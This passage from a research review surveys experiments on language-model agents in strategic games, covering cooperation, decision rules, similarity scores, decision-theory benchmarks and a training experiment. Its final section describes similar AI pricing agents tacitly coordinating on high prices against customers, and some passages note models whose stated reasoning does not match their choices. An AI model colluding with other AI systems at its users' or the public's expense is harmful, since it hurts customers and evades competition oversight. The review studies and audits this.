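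The researchers showed some agents their payoffs from earlier rounds and others their regret, meaning how much better the best route would have been given the other agents' choices. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the bridge.

| Record of past rounds | Payoffs and everyone's routes | Payoffs and own routes | Regret and everyone's routes | Regret and own routes |
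|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 10.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

For comparison, multiplicative weights averaged 13.9, and people in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8. Agents that saw payoffs often kept using dominated routes. Agents that saw regret mostly stopped, unsurprisingly, since their regret was zero after taking the bridge and positive after anything else. These agents ended up worse off than if they had all ignored the bridge and split evenly between the other routes.

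In the game without a bridge, agents with full transcripts used each route about equally on average, but in a typical round only about 15 per cent of them were on the emptier one. In one example history from the paper, 13 drivers took the lower route, 17 took the upper route in the next round, and 14 took the lower route in the round after that. This can happen if every driver follows the same rule of choosing the route that was emptier in the last round, because that route then fills up.

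### Rules read from written reasoning

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues made the best-known attempt to name the rules that models use. They had 22 models play 13 games, with 30 trials of each, and estimated a "reasoning depth" from the models' choices. An agent at depth zero chooses at random, an agent at depth one responds to random opponents, and deeper agents respond to a mixture of the shallower ones. They then read the reasoning traces of three models in three of the games. They classified each trace without knowing which model had produced it, and several of the researchers checked overlapping samples.

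| Model | Style found in its reasoning | Depth in competitive game | Depth in cooperation game | Depth in Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Maximin | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | Predicts the other player and responds, sometimes falls back on maximin | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Assumes the other player will pursue its own payoff | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

In nearly every trace, o1 said it would use minimax reasoning, meaning that it would compare worst cases. Jia and colleagues think this helped it in competitive games and made it too cautious in the others. Its choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't fit that explanation. Comparing worst cases there always leads to defection, which would have given o1 a high depth. Its depth of 0.14 means that in the fitted model about 87 per cent of its choices were random, so it cooperated at least 43 per cent of the time. Either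 o1 did not follow the rule it described, or it often misapplied it.

The cooperation game can't confirm the labels either. The ambitious action pays 8 or 0, and the safe action pays 7 or 5. The safe action has the better worst case, the smaller maximum regret and the higher average at even odds, so all three rules favour it. Choosing it also raises a model's depth score. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than o1 in this game, although the researchers describe R1 as trusting and o1 as cautious.

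Asking models to reason step by step raised Claude 3 Opus's depth in the competitive game from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Claude identified two actions with the same worst payoff, −5, and chose the one with the higher best payoff, as Nehama's tie-breaking rule would. GPT-4o also compared worst payoffs first, but it broke a tie by comparing average payoffs and made a worse choice.

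A model's written reasoning may not show what determines its choice. Some of the traces that Jia and colleagues read were only summaries. A model that writes "maximin" might have already selected an action and then produced a familiar argument for it.

### Cooperation in the last round

When a game has a known length, the final round is a better test of an agent's decision rule than the average over all rounds. Nobody can retaliate afterwards, so every rule that avoids dominated actions prescribes defection, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso found large differences in final-round behaviour between models from 2025 and 2026. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of ninth rounds but in no final rounds. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

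GPT-5 Nano's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits nearly every rule. Gemini's fits that of an expected-utility maximiser that expects others to reciprocate until the end. Claude's is harder to match to a rule. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. An agent that valued only the sum of both payoffs would have kept cooperating with defectors, because cooperating always raises the sum in this Prisoner's Dilemma. A satisficer that wanted more than the payoff from mutual defection would have returned to cooperation after both players defected. Claude may instead value fairness towards partners that have treated it well, and it mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its reasoning. However, there is little evidence on the newest models, because each played only once against each fixed strategy in each game.

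Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour matched none of the decision rules. It cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent defected, so it slightly rewarded defection.

### The same game in different units

If every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number *λ*, none of the three main rules changes its choice:

$$\sum_b p(b)\,\lambda u(a,b)=\lambda\,EU(a)$$

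$$\min_b \lambda u(a,b)=\lambda\min_b u(a,b)$$

$$\max_b[\lambda u^*(b)-\lambda u(a,b)]=\lambda\max_b[u^*(b)-u(a,b)]$$

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive factor changes each action's score by that factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between copies of the same model. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played 2,000 games in five languages.

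| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain, often in opposite directions. The largest changes came at scales below 1.

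Some other rules depend on the units, but they don't match Grok's behaviour well. An agent following the noisy choice rule, which takes better actions more often, chooses almost at random when the stakes are small and avoids dominated actions when they are large. In a single round, it should therefore cooperate less as the penalties grow, but Grok went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. A satisficer that accepts any penalty up to 5 would also behave differently at different scales. But at the largest scale, even mutual cooperation brings a penalty of 2,000, so the satisficer would keep switching instead of cooperating steadily as Grok did.

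Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok also did so across the larger scales. The researchers say their data don't establish why. Agents could have misread the penalties as points to collect. On that reading, the cooperative option gives 10 or 2 and the other gives 6 or 0, so a selfish agent would cooperate every time. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake more likely because they asked for the highest reward while listing penalties, but English produced the largest scale effects in four of the five models.

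The researchers then compared each agent's ten moves with four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and a rule that repeats successful actions and changes unsuccessful ones. Most sequences matched none of them. Of the sequences labelled tit-for-tat, 95 per cent matched it only approximately.

### Cooperation triggered by words

A language model might respond to the name of an action instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found strong evidence of this in four open models from 2024. Asked to choose an action without reasoning, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round of a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, while Llama 3 8B almost always defected. The three larger models still cooperated in about 90 per cent or more of rounds when the researchers removed the game's name and changed the payoffs without changing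 the incentives. But when the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", those models cooperated in between 36 and 52 per cent of rounds.

The researchers then read off at each layer which action the model would choose if the calculation stopped there. In Llama 3 8B, roughly the first three quarters of the layers favoured defecting. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 0.39. This late rise disappeared with the neutral labels. In the 70B model, the probability of cooperating peaked at 0.97 and ended at 0.82. By setting the strength of a single internal signal in the 8B model, the researchers could move its probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.93. However, when they extracted the signal again from new prompts, they got an almost unrelated one that barely worked in this test.

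The paper's results on 48 random games with neutral labels give little support to its conclusion that the words suppress equilibrium play the models are otherwise capable of. Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of these games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. The words also cannot explain the newer models' cooperation, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99 per cent of first rounds even when Affonso labelled the actions with random letters.

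The larger models' cooperation also depended on their partner. Any of them that played against Llama 3 8B, which tended to defect, soon defected too.

### Fairness that fades

Fairness could explain cooperation without a change of decision rule, since an agent that values fair outcomes can still maximise expected utility. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Gemini Pro agents in a resource-sharing game and a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities. In the first, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2, receive shares in proportion to their bids, and pay what they bid. In equilibrium both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, but either could earn about 1.2 by raising its own bid to 0.35.

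When the researchers told agents to maximise their profit in the current round, the agents settled at the equilibrium. The researchers explained to other agents that low bids would benefit everyone, and advised them to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. These agents ended up near the best joint outcome, though their prompt already contained most of the strategy.

Yao and colleagues used the agents' reasoning and choices to build a model in which each agent values its own payoff, the others' payoffs, and keeping its actions close to theirs. The weight on the others' payoffs drops sharply when another agent stops cooperating, and shrinks to zero as the last round approaches. An agent that cared about the others for their own sake would have no reason to stop caring at the end, so the fading weight looks more like self-interest combined with an expectation of reciprocity, as does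 Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the final round.

### The case that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that these departures from equilibrium needn't last. In Kang's theory, an agent assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using and updates them after each move. It then samples one of those strategies according to their probabilities and plays a best reply to it.

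Suppose a patient agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its opponent plays tit-for-tat and a 40 per cent chance that it always defects. It will cooperate about 60 per cent of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would pick whichever plan is better on average. As the agent learns which strategy it faces, the difference disappears. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that their initial beliefs give some weight to the truth. The proof does not cover some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

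Even if language models do reason this way, the theorem does not determine which outcome they reach. For patient players, both permanent defection and cooperation backed by the threat of retaliation are equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it instead reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

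Kang tested the theory with copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games, and reports that the results matched the theory's predictions. But the agents that planned ahead did so because Kang built sampling and planning into their procedure. The test is therefore better evidence about that procedure than about what the model does by default. Some evidence, including o3-mini's reasoning and Gemini's equilibrium play when it considers only the current round, suggests that models form beliefs and respond to them without such help. However, Kang cites research in which models' decisions did not follow from the probabilities they stated, and the models that Zheng and colleagues tested lost to a bot whose next move was always predictable.

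### Telling an agent which rule to use

If models don't reliably follow a known decision rule, a designer could instruct them to follow one. Yao and colleagues say that most models can follow an explicit instruction to play a best response with a given utility function, but no published experiment appears to have instructed language models to use maximin or minimax regret and then checked whether their choices complied.

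In the closest test of a different instruction, Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play single games of rock-paper-scissors. Without advice about randomness, the model chose rock 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt told it to choose randomly and explained that randomising was the best strategy, that rose to 87 per cent, so an opponent could have won most of those games by always playing paper.

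The model could answer only with a single letter, so it could not draw a random number first. A maximin instruction might therefore work in some games and not in others. In the Stag Hunt, the agent only has to compare a worst payoff of 0 with a guaranteed 3, but in a game where the maximin strategy is mixed, it must also randomise in the right proportions.

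## How language-model agents act when told that another agent reasons alike

A designer can tell an agent that its partner reasons as it does, without telling it which decision rule to follow. The agent must then work out what this implies, so its choice is evidence of which rule it follows. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an evidential decision theorist cooperates if the partner is similar enough, while a causal decision theorist defects however similar the partner is.

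### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested this with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, labelling the actions A0 and A1. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent was independently doing the same. They also gave the model a percentage score for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said that both agents saw this score. Each model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers raised the score from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and took ten samples at each step.

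When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0, then an abrupt switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0, full cooperation at high scores |
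| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent when the score is 80, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. With ten samples, the standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points, so the exact switching points are uncertain. Claude's fall from 70 per cent to zero is too large for sampling error to explain.

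### The calculation behind the switch

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of traces. The models seem to have cooperated because they thought it would increase their own payoff.

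Whether it pays depends on what the partner does when it doesn't match. Most traces that made this calculation treated the score *b* as the probability that the partner makes the same choice, and assumed that it otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation pays when *b* is above 1/2. In a few traces, the model assumed that a partner that doesn't match does the opposite. Defecting is then worth

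$$b+3(1-b)=3-2b$$

and cooperation pays only when *b* is above 3/4. A mixture of these two assumptions would produce switches at about the scores where the six models switched.

In one trace at 80 per cent, Claude calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, the values under the second assumption. In another, at 100 per cent, it argued that defecting is dominant and that an identical partner will see this too, so both will defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same way. Claude's peak may therefore arise because it weighs these two arguments and follows the dominance argument when the partner is nearly identical.

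At a score of exactly 50 per cent, the two actions have equal expected utility under the first assumption. Kimi cooperated in one trace at this score. In another, it used maximin to break the tie, defecting partly because that action has the higher minimum payoff.

The models' response to new payoffs is better evidence that they calculate. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator to one point more, lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2 and did not qualitatively change the models' choices, unlike the rescaled penalties in Han and colleagues' ten-round games. Gemini's switch was also sharper when the researchers set it to reason for longer. When they replaced the points with a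 ranking of the outcomes, the models usually invented points, often the standard ones, and calculated with them.

The calculation explains less in the three-player public goods game, where the threshold is also 1/2 but only Gemini contributed at high rates from a score of 60 per cent upwards. DeepSeek never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, Gemma contributed only at a score of 100 per cent, and Claude never contributed. Each extra contributor adds half a unit to a player's payoff whether or not the third player joins in, so an expected-utility maximiser shouldn't be deterred by the low chance that both others follow, which Kundu and colleagues put at 25 per cent for a score of 50 per cent. A model that holds back for this reason either has miscalculated or is more cautious than expected utility allows.

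Some models also misread very low similarity scores. In similarity equilibrium, a score of zero means that the two choices are independent. In Chicken, Gemini swerved only 70 per cent of the time at a score of zero and Gemma always went straight, although both usually swerved at higher scores. They reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite. But the other driver sees the same score, so two Gemma agents would always crash at that score.

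### What the score measures hardly matters

Kundu and colleagues tested whether it matters what a score measures by telling the models that their score came from one of ten sources. Seven were published tests, including expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and a survey of career interests. Another was the models' behaviour in the similarity experiment itself, and the last two were coin tosses and die rolls. The prompt urged the models to think hard about how important the source was.

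A similarity score based partly on whether an agent would like to drive a bus had nearly the same effect as one based on questions about decision theory. Naming a source for the score did change Claude's behaviour, however. Its cooperation now rose steadily with the score and was high from about 60 per cent.

For the coin tosses and die rolls, the prompt explained that an outside process, not the agents' own answers, had produced the sequences. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even when the score reached 100, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues compare this to research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

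The prompt makes this result harder to interpret. After describing the coin tosses, it still stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was (80 per cent, for example) and repeated what that meant. A model that cooperated might have relied on this statement rather than on the coin tosses. It would then have failed to check the evidence for the statement, but could still have reasoned correctly from it.

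Some of the models' other choices are harder to justify. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. When the prompt gave the score as a difference instead of a similarity (30 per cent "different" instead of 70 per cent "similar", for example), Claude defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only with a partner that was 0 per cent different. The two descriptions contain the same information, so an agent whose rule was based on that information would treat them alike.

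Most plausibly, several of these models share a form of reasoning close to evidential decision theory but rarely question the number they apply it to. The payoffs affect where they switch, as they should, but the source of the number mostly doesn't, even though it should determine how much weight the number gets.

### Copies, strangers and track records

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a repeated public goods game, and Kundu and colleagues report that contributions changed when the prompt described the other player as the same model instead of as another AI agent. The models may have treated the name as a label and favoured their own kind, or they may have expected a copy to choose as they did.

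In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested whether agents cooperate with copies of themselves because they prefer to help their own kind or because they expect a copy's choices to match theirs. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, they varied whether the partner was a copy or a stranger and whether its choices would match the agent's. When the partner's choices would match, agents cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy, whereas a preference for their own kind would have led them to cooperate more with the copy. What looked like self-recognition was therefore a response to the expected correlation, which is what an evidential decision theorist should respond to.

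The same study gives little reason to think all models share one rule. The same instruction about being rational moved different model families in opposite directions. Either response could count as rational, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to act against a copy. Telling two agents from different developers to be rational could therefore make their choices less alike. Za and colleagues also found that models differ markedly in how readily they forgive or exploit a partner. However, each model's habits were stable enough to predict. Using a model's choices in five to ten scenarios, their method explained on average about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

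A record of behaviour is better evidence of similarity than a similarity score in a prompt. In 2026 experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, agents saw either the full history of their play with each other or how each had played against the same scripted characters. In simple social dilemmas, agents that planned ahead settled consistently on stable cooperation. The researchers explain this with their theory of embedded agents, in which an agent treats its own decisions as evidence about its partner once the record suggests that the two are alike.

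Histories also allow other explanations for cooperation. An agent that has seen its partner cooperate with everyone can expect cooperation without considering whether the two are alike, and one that has seen its partner punish defectors has an ordinary reason to cooperate. Because the histories record play against scripted characters, the two agents have no direct grudge or debt between them, but the histories still reveal the partner's habits. Kundu and colleagues showed their agents only a score to prevent them from learning such habits. Their design isolates the effect of similarity better, but histories come closer to what an agent would need to check a claim of similarity.

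### When similar agents need to differ

Similar agents can also behave alike without being told they are similar. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching the answer of another participant of their kind, or for giving a different one. For a language model, the other participant was usually a separate copy of the same model.

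| | Same answer when matching pays | Same answer when differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of a language model | 72% | 27% |

Even with no reward for matching, copies of every model agreed substantially more often than people did. They responded to incentives, agreeing more when matching was rewarded and less when differing was rewarded. But they were much worse than people at giving different answers, even though two agents that each picked a letter at random would agree only one time in 26.

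The models often described the right strategy, which is to pick something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way may find the same one. Agreement fell when the researchers told the models to list many valid answers and then choose one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes generated text more random, also reduced agreement, but it made the models worse at matching. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies in all three conditions, which helped when they needed to differ and hurt when they needed to match.

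Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about its partner but had little effect on the outcomes. When players are rewarded for matching, a well-known city is a good answer whether the partner is a copy or someone who knows the same cities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the same information reverses an evidential agent's choice.

When agents fail to choose differently, the harm can be small but widespread. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can read either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different sources, 73 per cent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 per cent if both read the same source and so make the same mistakes.

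### Scores from real answers

Kundu and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from how five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests. The score for a pair was either the rate at which their answers agreed or one model's judgement of how similar it was to the other. The judging model saw the other's answers, explanations or both, but not its own answers. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores, and the table gives their average payoffs.

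| Source of the score | Agreement rate | Judged from answers and explanations | Judged from answers | Judged from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

With these payoffs, the average is always 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so 1.73 means the models cooperated 73 per cent of the time. They almost never cooperated when similarity was measured by agreement on the exam, where their answers differed a great deal. But when they judged their own similarity from the answers and explanations in the same exam, they rated themselves much more alike and cooperated over half the time. The other similarity scores based on agreement, or on both answers and explanations, ranged from 62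 to 99 per cent.

Some of those high scores were for pairs that included GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score in the first experiment. If it always defected and the other four models always cooperated, 80 per cent of choices would be cooperative and the average payoff would be 1.80, the same as the best result in the table. With each model playing every other model once and a copy of itself once, GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6 points and the others 1.6. Two agents can agree about moral dilemmas and still respond to similarity in opposite ways, so an honestly calculated score can lead cooperators to trust an agent that exploits them.

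Two copies of Claude may make the same choice less often than their similarity score suggests. At a score of 80 per cent, each cooperates about 70 per cent of the time. If they decide independently at that rate, their choices match about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### Similarity compared with contracts and mediators

Other arrangements can make it in an agent's own interest to cooperate without requiring agents to reason about similarity. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with the same six models in four social dilemmas. The simplest is repetition, where the same players meet again with some fixed probability after each round. With reputation, players change partners but can see a new partner's past behaviour.

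With mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party whose full plan they know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating gives a payoff of 2, while defecting independently gives only 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting.

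Contracts change the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both agree that a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the payments cancel out. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, under both causal and evidential decision theory.

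Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support as an equilibrium any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The models' results were much less equal. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports them on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average over four dilemmas |
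|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including the histories of past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did best because they are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation and decide how to respond to it. Adding more history made the reputation system work worse. The ranking applies to the versions tested, and a reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might do better.

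On the same scale, the similarity scores based on real answers produced results from 0.02 to 0.80. The highest matches the result for contracts, but the comparison favours the similarity scores, because their results come from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone and the contract results are averages over four games. One of those four was the public goods game, in which most models had responded poorly to similarity scores.

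Contracts also hold up better than similarity scores when successful agents spread. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. Without any arrangement, the result fell from 0.072 to 0.021, as the only model that sometimes cooperated died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose above 0.99. Similarity scores give no such protection if an agent like GPT-5.4 mini can earn 2.6 points while those that trust its score earn 1.6. Such an agent would spread until the others stopped trusting the scores or few of them were left to exploit.

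### What models say about decision theory

How a model acts when told that another agent reasons as it does may depend on its beliefs about decision theory. Redwood Research's DTBench uses 537 multiple-choice questions to test models' knowledge of decision theory and their attitudes towards it. According to Epoch AI, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and 407 of the 537 have objectively correct answers. One of these asks whether someone about to face a predictor with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. Random guessing scores 40 per cent, and the benchmark's creators believe that a perfect reasoner would score close to 100 per cent, because a second expert checked every answer.

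The other 130 questions ask what a model recommends where decision theories disagree. In one, two exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second to choose doesn't see the first's choice. These questions don't count towards the score, and the share of answers that match evidential decision theory measures only how far a model leans towards that theory.

More capable models lean further towards evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this with an early version of the questions, both for general ability and for ability on the decision-theory questions themselves. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, reports the same correlation. Greater ability may not cause the leaning, because much online discussion of Newcomb's problem comes from communities that favour taking one box, and better models may have absorbed more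 of it.

A model that rejects causal decision theory doesn't necessarily follow evidential decision theory. When asked repeatedly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six of them also said they would smoke in a second puzzle, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to answer. The simplest version of evidential decision theory recommends against smoking in this puzzle, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Smoking is consistent with functional decision theory, since the gene doesn't act through the agent's reasoning.

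The models also differed when the closed box might hold 1,001 dollars instead of a million and the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential decision theorist should then take both boxes, because that yields about 1,010 dollars on average, compared with about 991 for taking one. DeepSeek V3.2 switched to both boxes after a calculation like this. Grok 4 reached nearly the same numbers but still took one box, so its answer in the original problem didn't depend only on the average payoffs it calculated.

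### Training a model to defect against its copies

A developer can change a model's decision theory without intending to. In one 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The payoffs were one point lower than those used here: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player. They told the model in each prompt that the other player was another instance of itself, with the same weights and reading the same text.

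The method was reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a better grade:

1. Have the model respond to the same prompt 16 times.
2. Grade each response by the average points its action would earn against the other 15.
3. Subtract the group's average grade.
4. Make responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. Defectors average 17/15 points more than cooperators in any mixture, so training always favours defection unless all 16 responses choose the same action, in which case it favours neither.

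Yet the model does best if all its copies cooperate. Each extra cooperator raises the group's average by 1/16 of a point, but step 3 subtracts that average from every grade. This leaves only the effect of changing one response while the others stay the same, which is the comparison that causal decision theory makes. The training therefore rewards causal reasoning even if the model initially expects its copies to choose as it does.

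Before training, Kimi often reasoned its way to cooperation. The researchers stopped training after 70 steps, when its behaviour had settled. When they then asked it which decision theory is correct, it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the previously evidential answers.

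These results show that training on a game can change a model's answers to questions about abstract philosophy, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a new decision rule. Texts that defend defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma often appeal to causal decision theory, so a model that learns to defect might also pick up the associated opinions. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many people favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in that case, Kimi never answered yes before or after training.

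The researchers chose a simple environment to make the effect easy to detect. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models directly on games between twins. Other training with several agents could have a similar effect. It would be weaker and noisier but spread over far more examples, and nobody has a good estimate of the total. Developers may also be able to cancel the effect by training for the attitudes they want. If they don't, it could make similarity scores less useful for getting agents to cooperate, since the untrained Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that cooperated fully at high scores.

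### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Kundu and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate because they are similar may do so against their users or other people. In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, two competing sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes customers from the other. Cooperation means that both charge 5, the worst outcome for their customers. In their theory, this becomes the only equilibrium when similarity is above 2/3. Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, charging high prices when similarity scores were high, although DeepSeek mostly defected when the score reached 100.

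The sellers can reach that price without messages, threats or shared history if each believes that a rival reasoning the same way will also refuse to undercut. Ballestero and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who expects companies to ask whether an AI tool makes it easier to coordinate with competitors. A platform that showed pricing agents their similarity scores would make such coordination easier, even if it introduced the scores to help agents share work or resources.

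An auditor could still detect the result from the sellers' prices. When both charge 5, each earns 5, but either could have earned 6 by charging 4. Each seller therefore has a swap regret of at least 1 per round and would fail the audit that Hartline and colleagues propose for pricing algorithms, whatever it believed about the other's reasoning.
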